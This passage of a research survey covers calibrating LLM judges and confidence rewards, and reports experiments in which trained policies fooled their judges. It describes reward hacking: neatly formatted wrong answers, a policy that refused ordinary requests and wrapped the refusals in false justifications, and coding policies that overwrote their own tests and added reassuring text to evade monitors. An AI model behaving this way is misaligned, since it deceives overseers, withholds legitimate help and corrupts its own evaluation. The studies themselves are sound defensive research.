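The reported gain of up to 63% over standard training comes from Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 0.51 to 0.83. Standard training had left that model slightly worse than before, which makes the comparison unusually favorable. For Llama, the gain was 9%. Part of the advantage may also come from more stable output, because Liu and colleagues found that models given standard training often produced gibberish after an unclosed formatting tag. Choosing the training questions more thoroughly raised Qwen3-8B's score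 under standard training to 0.62, which would reduce the gain to about 34%.

The ablations, all on Llama-3.1-8B, change one part of the method at a time and show that the result depends heavily on the exact formula.

| Version of the method | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 41% |
| Factor of *Z* instead of 1 + *Z* | 0.69 | 17% |
| Factor of 2 + *Z* | 0.76 | 22% |
| Factor of 4 + *Z* | 0.71 | 21% |
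| Factor applied to below-average answers too | 0.69 | 19% |
| Factor applied to the whole advantage | 0.71 | 17% |
| *Z* based on the absolute difference | 0.77 | 38% |
| Match within 0.05 instead of 0.10 | 0.74 | 28% |

None of these variants beat standard training's score of 0.77, and most lost about half of the original method's accuracy. Liu and colleagues did not test a fixed factor, such as 2, in place of 1 + *Z*, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from self-judgment and how much from giving good answers more weight.

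They also tried using *Z* as a separate reward. This creates a loophole because a policy could output badly matched confidences, predict the mismatch, and still earn the full self-judgment reward. Applying the reward only to answers above a faithfulness threshold gave scores of up to 0.83, but accuracy was 22%. The original method limits the loophole by applying the factor only to answers with above-average faithfulness.

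Improving faithfulness did not reliably improve factual calibration. Compared with standard training, self-judgment improved Qwen3-8B's Brier score but worsened Llama's. These scores also do not show how well the confidence that a user would see predicts whether an answer is right.

In a final step, Liu and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to rewrite each answer, replacing its numerical confidence with hedges whose average human rating matches that number. This matching relies partly on the crowdworkers' ratings described above. Faithfulness barely changed after rewriting, at 0.83 for Qwen3-8B and 0.82 for Llama, but a model, not a person, judged how confident the rewritten sentences sounded.

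Self-judgment is also prone to a known bias. Panickssery and colleagues (2024), cited by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, found that models acting as evaluators tend to prefer their own outputs. That finding is about preference, not confidence, but a model that overrates its work may also overrate how well its confidence matches its internal state. The formula used by Liu and colleagues does little to discourage this. If a policy always predicts a perfect match but only half of its sentences have one, *Z* is still 0.75, and the answer keeps seven eighths of the highest possible weight. The self-feedback method is more vulnerable to this bias because nothing outside the model checks its ranking.

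## Experiments with judges whose scores are calibrated first

When a reward compares a policy's stated confidence with a judge's score, errors in the score become errors in the confidence. Some researchers therefore try to convert the score into a calibrated probability before training starts.

### How overconfident judges are

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as judges on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. In each pair, one answer is right and the other is subtly wrong. Each judge picked an answer and stated its confidence. The table shows results for six of the judges.

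| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Ten of the 14 judges had Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score a judge would get by stating 50% every time. Measuring GPT-4o's confidence in other ways did not improve its calibration. Its ECE was 0.45 with token probabilities. It was 0.47 when Tian and colleagues asked ten times and counted how often the same verdict came back, a method that can't detect a mistake the judge makes every time.

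These figures may exaggerate the problem. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the scoring probably counts ties, or verdicts that change with the order of the answers, as errors. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and JudgeBench is designed to be hard. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found much smaller errors on easier material. The stated confidence of a 70B Llama judge had an ECE of 0.145 on JudgeBench but only 0.045 on RewardBench. Judges are right more often on RewardBench, so a judge that is nearly always certain looks better calibrated there.

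### Option order and the Platt fit

A judge's verdict can depend on the order of the options, so Agnihotri and Kapoor ask every question in both orders and average the results. If a judge gives "correct" a probability of 0.66 when that option comes first and 0.78 when it comes second, the averaged score is 0.72.

Agnihotri and Kapoor compared two judges built on the same 27B Qwen model. The ordinary judge takes its score from the model's token probabilities. The other, FxAI-DM, is a "decision model" built by FuturixAI, where Agnihotri and Kapoor work. It has an extra trained output layer that returns a probability for each of up to 255 options, and it writes no text. Without averaging, the ordinary judge lost 5.4 percentage points of accuracy on PPE, a collection of model answers with known correctness, and 8.8 points on another benchmark, while FxAI-DM lost at most 0.8 points.

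The next step is a Platt fit, the two-number adjustment described earlier. If *s* is the averaged score, the adjusted score is

*r* = σ(*a* ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) + *b*),

where σ is the logistic function. For FxAI-DM, the 1,024 labelled answers gave *a* = 1.04 and *b* = −0.56. For the ordinary judge, they gave 0.72 and −0.80. A score of 0.80 therefore becomes 0.71 from FxAI-DM but 0.55 from the ordinary judge, whose high scores needed a larger cut.

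Because *a* is positive, the fit never changes which of two answers scores higher. It can correct the level of a judge's scores but can't make the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones. After a fit on 100 labelled answers from PPE, the two judges had almost the same ECE, 0.058 and 0.059, but FxAI-DM's AUROC was 0.81 and the ordinary judge's was 0.71.

A calibration fitted on one subject may also fail on another. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted both judges on mathematics answers and applied the result, unchanged, to four other kinds of question. The table gives ECE before and after calibration.

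| Subject | FxAI-DM: before | After | Ordinary judge: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| Following instructions | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Code | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

The mathematics fit helped FxAI-DM slightly on every subject but made the ordinary judge worse on all of them. Code remained a problem for both. Only 74% of the programs that FxAI-DM scored above 0.9 before the fit were correct, perhaps because a judge that reads a program without running it can miss rare inputs that make the program fail. Refitting on 100 labelled programs reduced FxAI-DM's ECE on code to 0.090.

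### Reading confidence from inside the judge

Radharapu and colleagues estimate a judge's confidence from its hidden states, the numbers that the network computes as it reads and writes. The judge writes out its reasoning and how uncertain it is before it gives a verdict, so the hidden states can also reflect its stated doubt. A linear probe then uses a weighted sum of the hidden-state values at the last token to predict whether the verdict is right. They choose the weights by minimizing the Brier score on PPE, which in their version includes both questions with right answers and pairs that people ranked by preference.

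The table gives ECE for two judges. "Vote" is the share of ten repeated verdicts that agree with the majority. Computing it takes about ten times as much computation as the probe. The probe was not trained on JudgeBench or RewardBench.

| Test set | Llama 70B: stated | Vote | Probe | Qwen 32B: stated | Vote | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
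| PPE, preferences | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe did best on the hard questions and worst on the easy ones. Radharapu and colleagues explain that its estimates are cautious, which makes them too low on RewardBench, where the judges are usually right. They see this caution as an advantage in medicine or law, where confident mistakes are harmful. In reinforcement learning it would be an error, because a policy rewarded for matching the probe's estimates would learn to understate its confidence on easy questions. Radharapu and colleagues suggest giving uncertain verdicts less weight in training, but they tested only the judges.

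### Preferences and second opinions

Some questions have no right answer to calibrate against. For these, Agnihotri and Kapoor point to work by Li and colleagues (2025), who calibrate judges to the distribution of human preferences. If 70 of 100 people prefer one answer, the judge's target is 0.7, not 1. Such a judge can represent disagreement, but it only predicts people's choices, so if those people mark down justified hedging, even a perfectly calibrated judge will reproduce that bias.

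Calibrated scores also let a developer pass doubtful cases to a stronger judge or a person. Suppose the developer accepts verdicts scored at 0.9 or above and gets a second opinion on the rest. If the scores are calibrated, at most about one in ten accepted verdicts is wrong. With FxAI-DM's uncorrected scores on code, about one in four would be wrong. Radharapu and colleagues found that their probe's most confident verdicts were more accurate than those chosen by stated confidence, but fewer, so more cases would need a second opinion.

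Tian and colleagues have an additional model read the verdicts and written critiques of several judges and make the final decision. They report that this improved both accuracy and calibration.

### Training a policy on the calibrated score

Agnihotri and Kapoor used their calibrated judge, FxAI-DM, to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with GRPO on 5,584 competition mathematics problems. At each of 100 steps, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 32 problems. The runs differed only in the reward, which came from an answer key, a coin toss, the ordinary judge or FxAI-DM. The coin toss served as a control because earlier work had found that Qwen models can improve even with random rewards.

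They then tested the policies against reference answers on MATH500 (500 problems) and two years of the AIME competition (30 problems per year).

| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average length on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% | 11.3% | 9.4% | 837 tokens |
| Random | 72.8% | 12.3% | 8.5% | 863 |
| Ordinary judge, calibrated | 75.5% | 12.9% | 10.0% | 856 |
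| FxAI-DM, calibrated | 76.8% | 16.5% | 10.8% | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 14.4% | 13.1% | 1,049 |

On MATH500, training with FxAI-DM worked as well as training with the answer key, without using any reference answers. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.75 points worse to 1.5 points better, so any real shortfall is probably small. Most of the gain came from difficult problems, and accuracy on the hardest level rose from 44.8% to 51.7%. Policies trained either way learned to write longer solutions, which makes it less likely that the extra length was just a way to get higher scores from the judge.

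The result does not show that calibration was responsible. The ordinary judge's scores were much less well calibrated during training, yet its policy finished only 1.3 points behind, a difference that could be due to chance. Both judges' scores had also gone through order averaging and a Platt fit. No run used raw scores, so the experiment can't show what the fit added.

There is reason to expect that calibration added little, because GRPO compares answers to the same problem and the fit leaves their order unchanged. The fit turns FxAI-DM scores of 0.9 and 0.5 into 0.85 and 0.36, which widens the gap and so strengthens the training step, but still favors the same answer. Also, in 57% of the groups, all eight solutions were right or all eight were wrong, so there was no difference in correctness for either judge to detect.

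### Whether the judge stayed calibrated

A fit made before training can go out of date as the policy changes. To check for this, Agnihotri and Kapoor compared the judges' scores with the answer key on all 25,600 solutions the policy wrote during each run.

| Judge, on the policy's own solutions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FxAI-DM | 0.074 | 0.077 | 0.956 |
| Ordinary judge | 0.141 | 0.106 | 0.943 |

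FxAI-DM's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout the 100 steps. If the policy had been learning to fool the judge, the score would have risen above the accuracy. But the run was short, and policies trained on uncalibrated judges have sometimes learned to fool them.

Both judges were therefore underconfident, although the uncalibrated scores had been too high on the answers used for the fit. A change in difficulty probably caused this. Only 36% of those answers were right, because they came from older and weaker models such as Llama-3-8B and Claude 3 Haiku. The fit lowered the scores to match that rate, and probably lowered them too far for a policy that was right more often.

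On harder problems, FxAI-DM this time overestimated how often solutions were right. Agnihotri and Kapoor selected 1,758 problems that the untrained policy had solved at most three times in eight and trained a new policy on them for 50 steps. FxAI-DM's probability that a solution was right averaged 0.28, but only 17% of the solutions were right, and its ECE rose to 0.11. Counting a score above 0.5 as acceptance, it accepted 65% of the right solutions and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones. Because most solutions were wrong, about two in five of the solutions it accepted were wrong.

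In this run, the judge also gave credit for partial progress. FxAI-DM estimated where the first error occurred, and from that the share of steps before it, *g*. If *r* is the calibrated probability that the answer is right, the reward is *r* + 0.5*g*(1 − *r*). A solution that is certainly wrong (*r* = 0) but whose first error comes halfway through (*g* = 0.5) earns 0.25.

A test on 800 failed solutions gave some support to FxAI-DM's estimates of where the errors were. When the untrained policy resumed the solutions from just before the step that FxAI-DM had flagged, it reached the right answer 13.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% when the flagged step was included. Including a random step made no such difference.

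The policy trained this way scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for the one trained with the answer key. Correct solutions earned 0.73 on average and incorrect ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than with the answer key, which gives 1 and 0. Agnihotri and Kapoor blame the judge's overconfidence, but some of the 0.41 is deliberate credit for progress. Adding the progress credit to the answer key gave the highest score, 75.7%, but all the differences among the three trained policies could be due to chance.

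All these results come from one run per reward, one small policy and one subject. The judge is about 15 times the size of the policy, so some of the benefit may simply come from a strong model teaching a weak one. The company that built FxAI-DM also ran the test, so independent researchers have reason to repeat it.

The main gap in this evidence about calibrating a policy is that the policy never stated a confidence. The figures suggest that if it had, under a squared-error reward based on the judge's scores, the confidence that earned the most reward would average about 28% on the hard problems, where only 17% of the solutions were right. On the full set, it would understate the policy's accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

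### Rewarding an option with the outcome minus its probability

A decision model's output is a set of probabilities, so reinforcement learning can calibrate it without having the model write out a confidence score. For example, the model can sample one option from its probabilities and receive a reward equal to the outcome (1 if the option is right, 0 if not) minus the probability it gave that option.

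Suppose the model gives option A a probability of 0.7 and option B 0.3, on a kind of question where A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. Choosing A gives an average reward of 0.6 − 0.7, or −0.1, and choosing B gives 0.4 − 0.3, or +0.1. Training therefore moves probability from A to B until A reaches 0.6, where both rewards average zero. If the reward were the outcome alone, without subtracting the model's probability, A would average 0.6 and B 0.4 throughout training, which would push A's probability towards 1.

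The general proof takes two lines. Let *p*ₖ be the probability of option *k*, and let *y*ₖ be 1 if that option is right and 0 otherwise. Write ∇ for the slope with respect to the model's weights. Reinforcement learning moves the weights by the reward times ∇ ln *p*ₖ for the sampled option, so the average step is proportional to

Σ *p*ₖ(*y*ₖ − *p*ₖ) ∇ ln *p*ₖ = Σ (*y*ₖ − *p*ₖ) ∇*p*ₖ,

because *p*ₖ ∇ ln *p*ₖ equals ∇*p*ₖ. The Brier score summed over all the options is Σ (*p*ₖ − *y*ₖ)², and its slope is 2 Σ (*p*ₖ − *y*ₖ) ∇*p*ₖ. The average step is exactly −½ times that slope, so the model moves straight downhill on the Brier score.

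This works only if the program treats the reward as a fixed number when it computes the step. The reward is not a proper score, so maximizing it directly would give the wrong probability. If A is right 80% of the time, the average reward is highest when the model gives A a probability of 0.65, not 0.8. Subtracting the group average, as GRPO does, leaves the direction of the average step unchanged, but dividing by the group's standard deviation can change it.

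A judge's score can replace *y*ₖ when there is no answer key. The model's probability for each option then moves towards the judge's average score for that option. Calibrating the judge first would matter directly in this case, because any error in the level of its scores becomes an error in the model's probabilities. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, by contrast, an error shared by all the scores for a problem would have cancelled out, because GRPO subtracts the group average.

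### Jev and "RLJF"

TypeSafe released Jev, a commercial decision model, in September 2026. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes how a user submits a text with one or more questions and gets numbers back. Jev returns a probability for a yes/no question, a probability for each option in a choice, and a point on a scale for a rating.

In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), calls the training method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions" and explains calibration as higher confidence meaning higher accuracy. That describes how well confidence ranks answers, which AUROC measures, but a model can rank its answers well and still be overconfident.

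*Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) reports a small test in which Jev sorted customers' messages from a public dataset into 77 categories. Answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44%. Rescaling the confidences by a single factor, fitted on 50 labelled messages, cut the calibration error by a third.

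Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, argues that no such model can be calibrated for every user, because calibration depends on the data as well as the model. Suppose Jev gives a spam probability of 0.7 to two kinds of email, one that is spam 90% of the time and one that is spam 50% of the time. The 0.7 is accurate for a company that receives equal numbers of each, but 20 points too high for one that receives only the second kind. A model that could tell the two kinds apart would avoid this error, so "can't" is too strong. But the error arises easily. In the mathematics experiment, FxAI-DM's scores were too low on one set of problems and too high on a harder one, with the same fit. Molas recommends that users treat Jev's outputs as scores and recalibrate them on their own labelled examples.

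Other companies soon released decision models, and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, presents them as a cheap alternative to language-model judges. People have also used Jev's outputs as a reward. Galego's informal 2026 article on Hugging Face calls this "Reinforcement learning from Jev feedback", or RLJF. The name refers only to using Jev as the judge, not to reinforcement learning from judge feedback in general. Agnihotri and Kapoor list RLJF among methods that train a language model on a judge's probabilities, and mark it as neither calibrated nor corrected for option order. Even if Jev is well calibrated, a reward that scores only the policy's answers does not train the policy's stated confidence.

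## Experiments in which models learned to fool their judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained policies against one reward model and scored them with a second that stood in for human raters. As training continued, scores from the first kept rising, while scores from the second peaked and then fell, which they called overoptimization.

In 2026, several groups found similar patterns with language models as judges, and tested defenses that need no human labels.

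### A check the judge never saw

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and judged them without a reference answer. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Zhou turned off the model's reasoning mode, which kept its accuracy low, and compared its final answers with an answer key not used in training.

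On 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%. The wrong answers that passed were shorter on average after training than before, so padding does not explain the rise. They were neatly set out but contained arithmetic errors.

When Zhou used the same algorithm and data but rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts, the pass rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by three percentage points. Rewarding the judge's verdicts had therefore caused the inflation.

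The gap between pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed the policy's error rate, so it must be small when the policy is usually right. With reasoning turned on, the model got 84% of a related set of problems right before training, and the gap after training was only 0.09. Zhou also repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose without a matching rise in accuracy. In the other two, the pass rate did not rise.

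### What a fooled judge would do to confidence

Zhou did not ask the policy for a confidence, so we can only infer the effect on calibration. Under the squared-error reward for a fallible judge derived earlier, the policy does best by stating the probability that the judge will accept its answer. After Zhou's training, it would then state about 94% for answers that are right 20% of the time. Its ECE would be 0.74, and its Brier score would be about 0.71, compared with a Brier score of 0.16 for a policy that always stated 20%.

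The judge accepted about 97% of right answers and 91% of wrong ones. A policy rewarded for matching its confidence to this judge's verdicts would learn to be nearly certain of wrong answers, and its confidence would barely separate them from right ones. A developer who measured calibration against the same verdicts would miss the problem, because the Brier score would be only about 0.06.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the frequency of errors matters less than whether the model being trained can learn to trigger them. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 when the reward was reversed on 40% of its training questions, compared with 76% when none were reversed. In another, a checker wrongly accepted responses that contained a particular word, and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

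Random errors in a judge's verdicts would probably distort a model's confidence more than they would reduce its accuracy. If 40% of the verdicts were reversed at random, then by the fallible-judge formula, a policy rewarded for matching them would learn to keep every confidence between 40% and 60%.

### Panels of judges

One defense is to ask several judges from different developers and accept an answer only if they all do. Zhou had other models judge the Qwen policy's answers before and after training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

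| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, unanimous | 44% | 55% |

The policy had trained only on Qwen3-4B's verdicts, but its errors became more convincing to every judge. The panel, which accepted an answer only if all three judges did, accepted 55% of wrong answers in this run and an average of 65% across three runs. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would still have accepted 47% (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). The panel therefore failed mainly because each judge accepted so many wrong answers, and the overlap between their mistakes made the result somewhat worse.

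When the panel's verdict was used as the training reward, accuracy did not change, but the share of the policy's wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. For Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, the share rose from 56% to 85%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel provides. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their votes with the majority view of 100 people. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effectively independent votes is

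*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. The panel agreed with the human majority 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time, so unanimity does not justify confidence close to 100%. Kohli chose questions on which people often disagree, and the gap would probably be smaller on clearer ones.

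More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging cannot remove an error that all the judges share. A panel also multiplies the work of judging, because every member must read every answer.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's most successful defense was to have the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. Telling the judge to recompute each answer and reject it when uncertain still left a false-positive rate of 0.719 on a sample of 128 problems. When the judge wrote its own answer first, the rate fell to 0.012, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

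A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 0.07. The judge told to recompute had a false-positive rate of 0.719, so the answer it was shown must have influenced it.

Zhou then based the training reward on a stricter version in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. By the same inference as before, a policy rewarded for matching these verdicts would learn to state about 20% confidence, which is its actual accuracy. The reward did not make the policy more accurate.

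This defense takes more compute because the judge has to solve every problem. In the Gemma experiment, Zhou allowed the solving judge up to 2,048 tokens per verdict, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge.

The benefit of having the judge answer first also depends on whether the judge can find the answer. Zhou tested this on programming problems by having judges pick the best of 16 programs and measuring the gap between their approval of the chosen program and its results on hidden tests. Answering first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8B judge, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7B judge, most of whose own solutions were wrong. If the judge cannot answer a question, the limit on false positives is too high to offer much protection, and the judge will also reject right answers that differ from its own.

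In the GSM8K experiment, the judge got 93% of the problems right when it could reason, so its answers could nearly serve as an answer key. But expressing doubt matters most on questions at the edge of a policy's knowledge, where a judge of similar ability may have no good answer to commit to. The method also requires final answers that a program can match. Zhou leaves essays, advice and other open-ended answers to future work.

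### Judges that reason before scoring

For open-ended requests, a developer can have the judge reason at length before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared such judges with ones that give a score immediately. They used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge. They used its scores, from 0 to 9, both to train smaller Qwen3 judges and to evaluate the policies.

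Policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually scored high with those judges, but their scores from the reference judge fell. This happened with every size of judge from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, although larger judges delayed it. Giving a 14B judge rubrics written by the reference judge did not prevent it.

Policies trained with reasoning judges also did well with the reference judge, but some had learned to deceive it. Llama-3.1-8B learned to refuse ordinary requests and surround the refusal with false text that made it look justified. The researchers read more than 100 outputs and consistently found this pattern. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to target the deception, but the judge still failed to detect it.

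The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. In the creative writing section of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

A judge's agreement with the reference judge before policy training did not predict how well the trained policies would do. The 14B judge without reasoning had an agreement score of 87.8, where 100 is perfect, and the 4B judge with reasoning had 85.9. Only the policies trained with the 4B judge did well with the reference judge.

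Reasoning judges also require a lot of computing power. Liu, Yu and colleagues used 32 graphics processors to train each policy and another 32 to run its judge, for about 120 hours. The judges had learned from the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. Reasoning judges trained without that written reasoning led to the same open reward hacking as judges that did not reason.

These results weaken the case for using a stronger model to check a policy's calibration. If the policy's outputs fool the stronger model too, that model will count false claims as correct, and the policy's confidence in them will look justified.

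### Verifier errors and gaps in the rubric

A judge that scores against a rubric can misapply the criteria, or apply them correctly and still reward a poor answer because the rubric omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured these two problems separately.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B to grade its answers against rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of newly credited criteria that three frontier models all judged unmet. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Typical grading mistakes were accepting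 an answer that met only part of a criterion and crediting a claim that the answer only implied.

The stronger verifier did not solve the second problem. On medical questions, the three frontier models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

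Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were poorly balanced. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded including particular content, and less than 9% to criteria that penalized errors or other unwanted content. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could be misleading or overconfident. If the policy were trained to match its stated confidence to such a score, its confidence could rise while its answers became less accurate, even if the verifier made no mistakes.

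They also propose a warning signal that doesn't require another judge. The policy writes answers when given the rubric, and a program measures how much less probability the policy assigns to those answers without it. When this difference stops shrinking, the policy has probably stopped learning what the rubric requires. The signal closely tracked the rubric scores from the frontier models and reached its best value within 100 training steps of when those scores reached theirs. Because it tracks what the rubric measures, it is unlikely to reveal problems the rubric doesn't cover.

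The evidence comes from one run per setting, and the reference judges were themselves language models, which a policy can also learn to fool.

### The SimpleQA run and held-out checks

A judge can be fooled even when it has the right answers. In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) trained four models with four mixtures of rewards, and one of the 16 runs behaved strangely. In that run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA questions, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the reference. After about 400 steps, the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, which was not part of the training, rose from about 5% to about 95%.

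The answers had not improved. At the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the responses to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions as correct, which was lower than on the training curve, and 85% of those marked correct did not contain the reference answer. Of all the responses, 6.7% contained it, compared with 8.0% before training. Su's summary describes the 6.7% as a share of the responses marked correct, but the accompanying table gives it as a share of all responses.

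The model had adopted a heavily structured format that GPT-4o scored more highly. To confirm this, Su had GPT-4o add similar formatting to the untrained model's responses without changing their content, which raised their judged accuracy from 5.3% to 17.3%. Grading the responses again would not have revealed the problem, because the judge's results hardly changed over five repetitions. Su later switched to a much shorter grading prompt and did not see the behavior again. The new prompt may have helped, but only one run in 16 had shown the behavior with the old one.

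A simple text search exposed the problem because it did not depend on the judge. Such a search can miss correct answers that use different words, so it is better at detecting a problem than at measuring accuracy. The cases used to check a judge also need to be separate from those used to design it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes one judge that agreed with human labels on 80% of the cases used to tune its prompt but on only 51.9% of the full set.

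A developer without reference answers can automate Su's reformatting test. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma) changes the form of an output, keeps its content, and checks whether the score changes. In the paper's reinforcement learning tests, 78.4% of the alarms were correct, and the method caught 81.7% of the cases that experts had identified. The test can't detect a false claim that is equally convincing in any format.

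A held-out check shows that training has gone wrong but does not correct it. Using a trusted answer key in some training steps can help, though one study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi suggests that the key must be used often. When it was used every tenth step, learning that would otherwise have stalled merely slowed. Preventing accuracy from collapsing required using the key every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the feature that fooled the checker.

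### Predicting which flaw a policy will find

A developer could instead look for a judge's flaws before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that the judge's false-positive rate alone does not predict which flaw a policy will exploit, because the policy also has to produce the kind of response that the judge wrongly accepts. They multiply the false-positive rate by the share of the policy's responses that are of that kind, and call the result exposure. If 2% of the policy's responses are of that kind and the judge wrongly accepts half of them, a training step with 256 responses will reward about 2.6 of them.

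They tested this by first teaching the policy to occasionally produce 14 kinds of response with little or no content. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first flaw it exploited always had the highest exposure. The false-positive rate alone identified that flaw in only six of the 12. A judge with an accuracy of 0.979 before training was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while a less accurate judge, at 0.933, was exploited in one of three.

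Exploitation occurred only on hard problems because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If only one response in a group of eight is accepted, its advantage is about 2.5 after the usual rescaling. If six are accepted, each has an advantage of only about 0.5. An empty response that fools the judge is therefore reinforced most strongly when the policy rarely finds the right answer. A confidence reward would thus be most likely to go wrong on the questions where a calibrated policy should state low confidence.

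Lyu and colleagues needed only 4,000 sampled responses per starting policy for the audit. It covers only flaws that someone has already thought to test, and it predicts which one the policy will exploit first, not what the policy may discover later. Without the initial teaching, the policy exploited none of these flaws within 300 steps.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar test in which researchers planted known biases in a rubric-based judge. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

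### Penalties and distance from the starting model

Another defense is to add a monitor that looks for cheating and lowers the reward when it finds any. Wong, Engels and Nanda tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), using Qwen3-4B on programming problems in which a solution could overwrite its own tests. With a language model as the monitor and a simple penalty, most of the ten runs still ended in cheating.

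The policy had learned to add explanations and reassuring messages that made the cheating look innocent. In the three runs examined, the monitor's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Artificial monitors that made random errors did at least as well as real ones that were equally or more accurate, because a policy can't learn to exploit random errors.

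Small or infrequent penalties did not stop the cheating, but large ones caused other problems. When the penalty rose with the monitor's score and counted twice as much as the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs ended with a policy that gave almost no correct answers. Removing suspicious answers from training instead of penalizing them did not help when the monitor was a language model.

Wong and colleagues had more success with short biographies, which are closer to the long factual texts researchers have used to train models to state their confidence. The reward depended on the number of facts, the share that were true and the overall quality, and the policy learned to add false facts. A simple penalty from a judge had no effect. The behavior stopped when the researchers combined a more capable judge, a lower alarm threshold and easier training topics. The lower threshold also penalizes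 a larger number of honest answers. The results come from one small model and a type of cheating the researchers already knew about.

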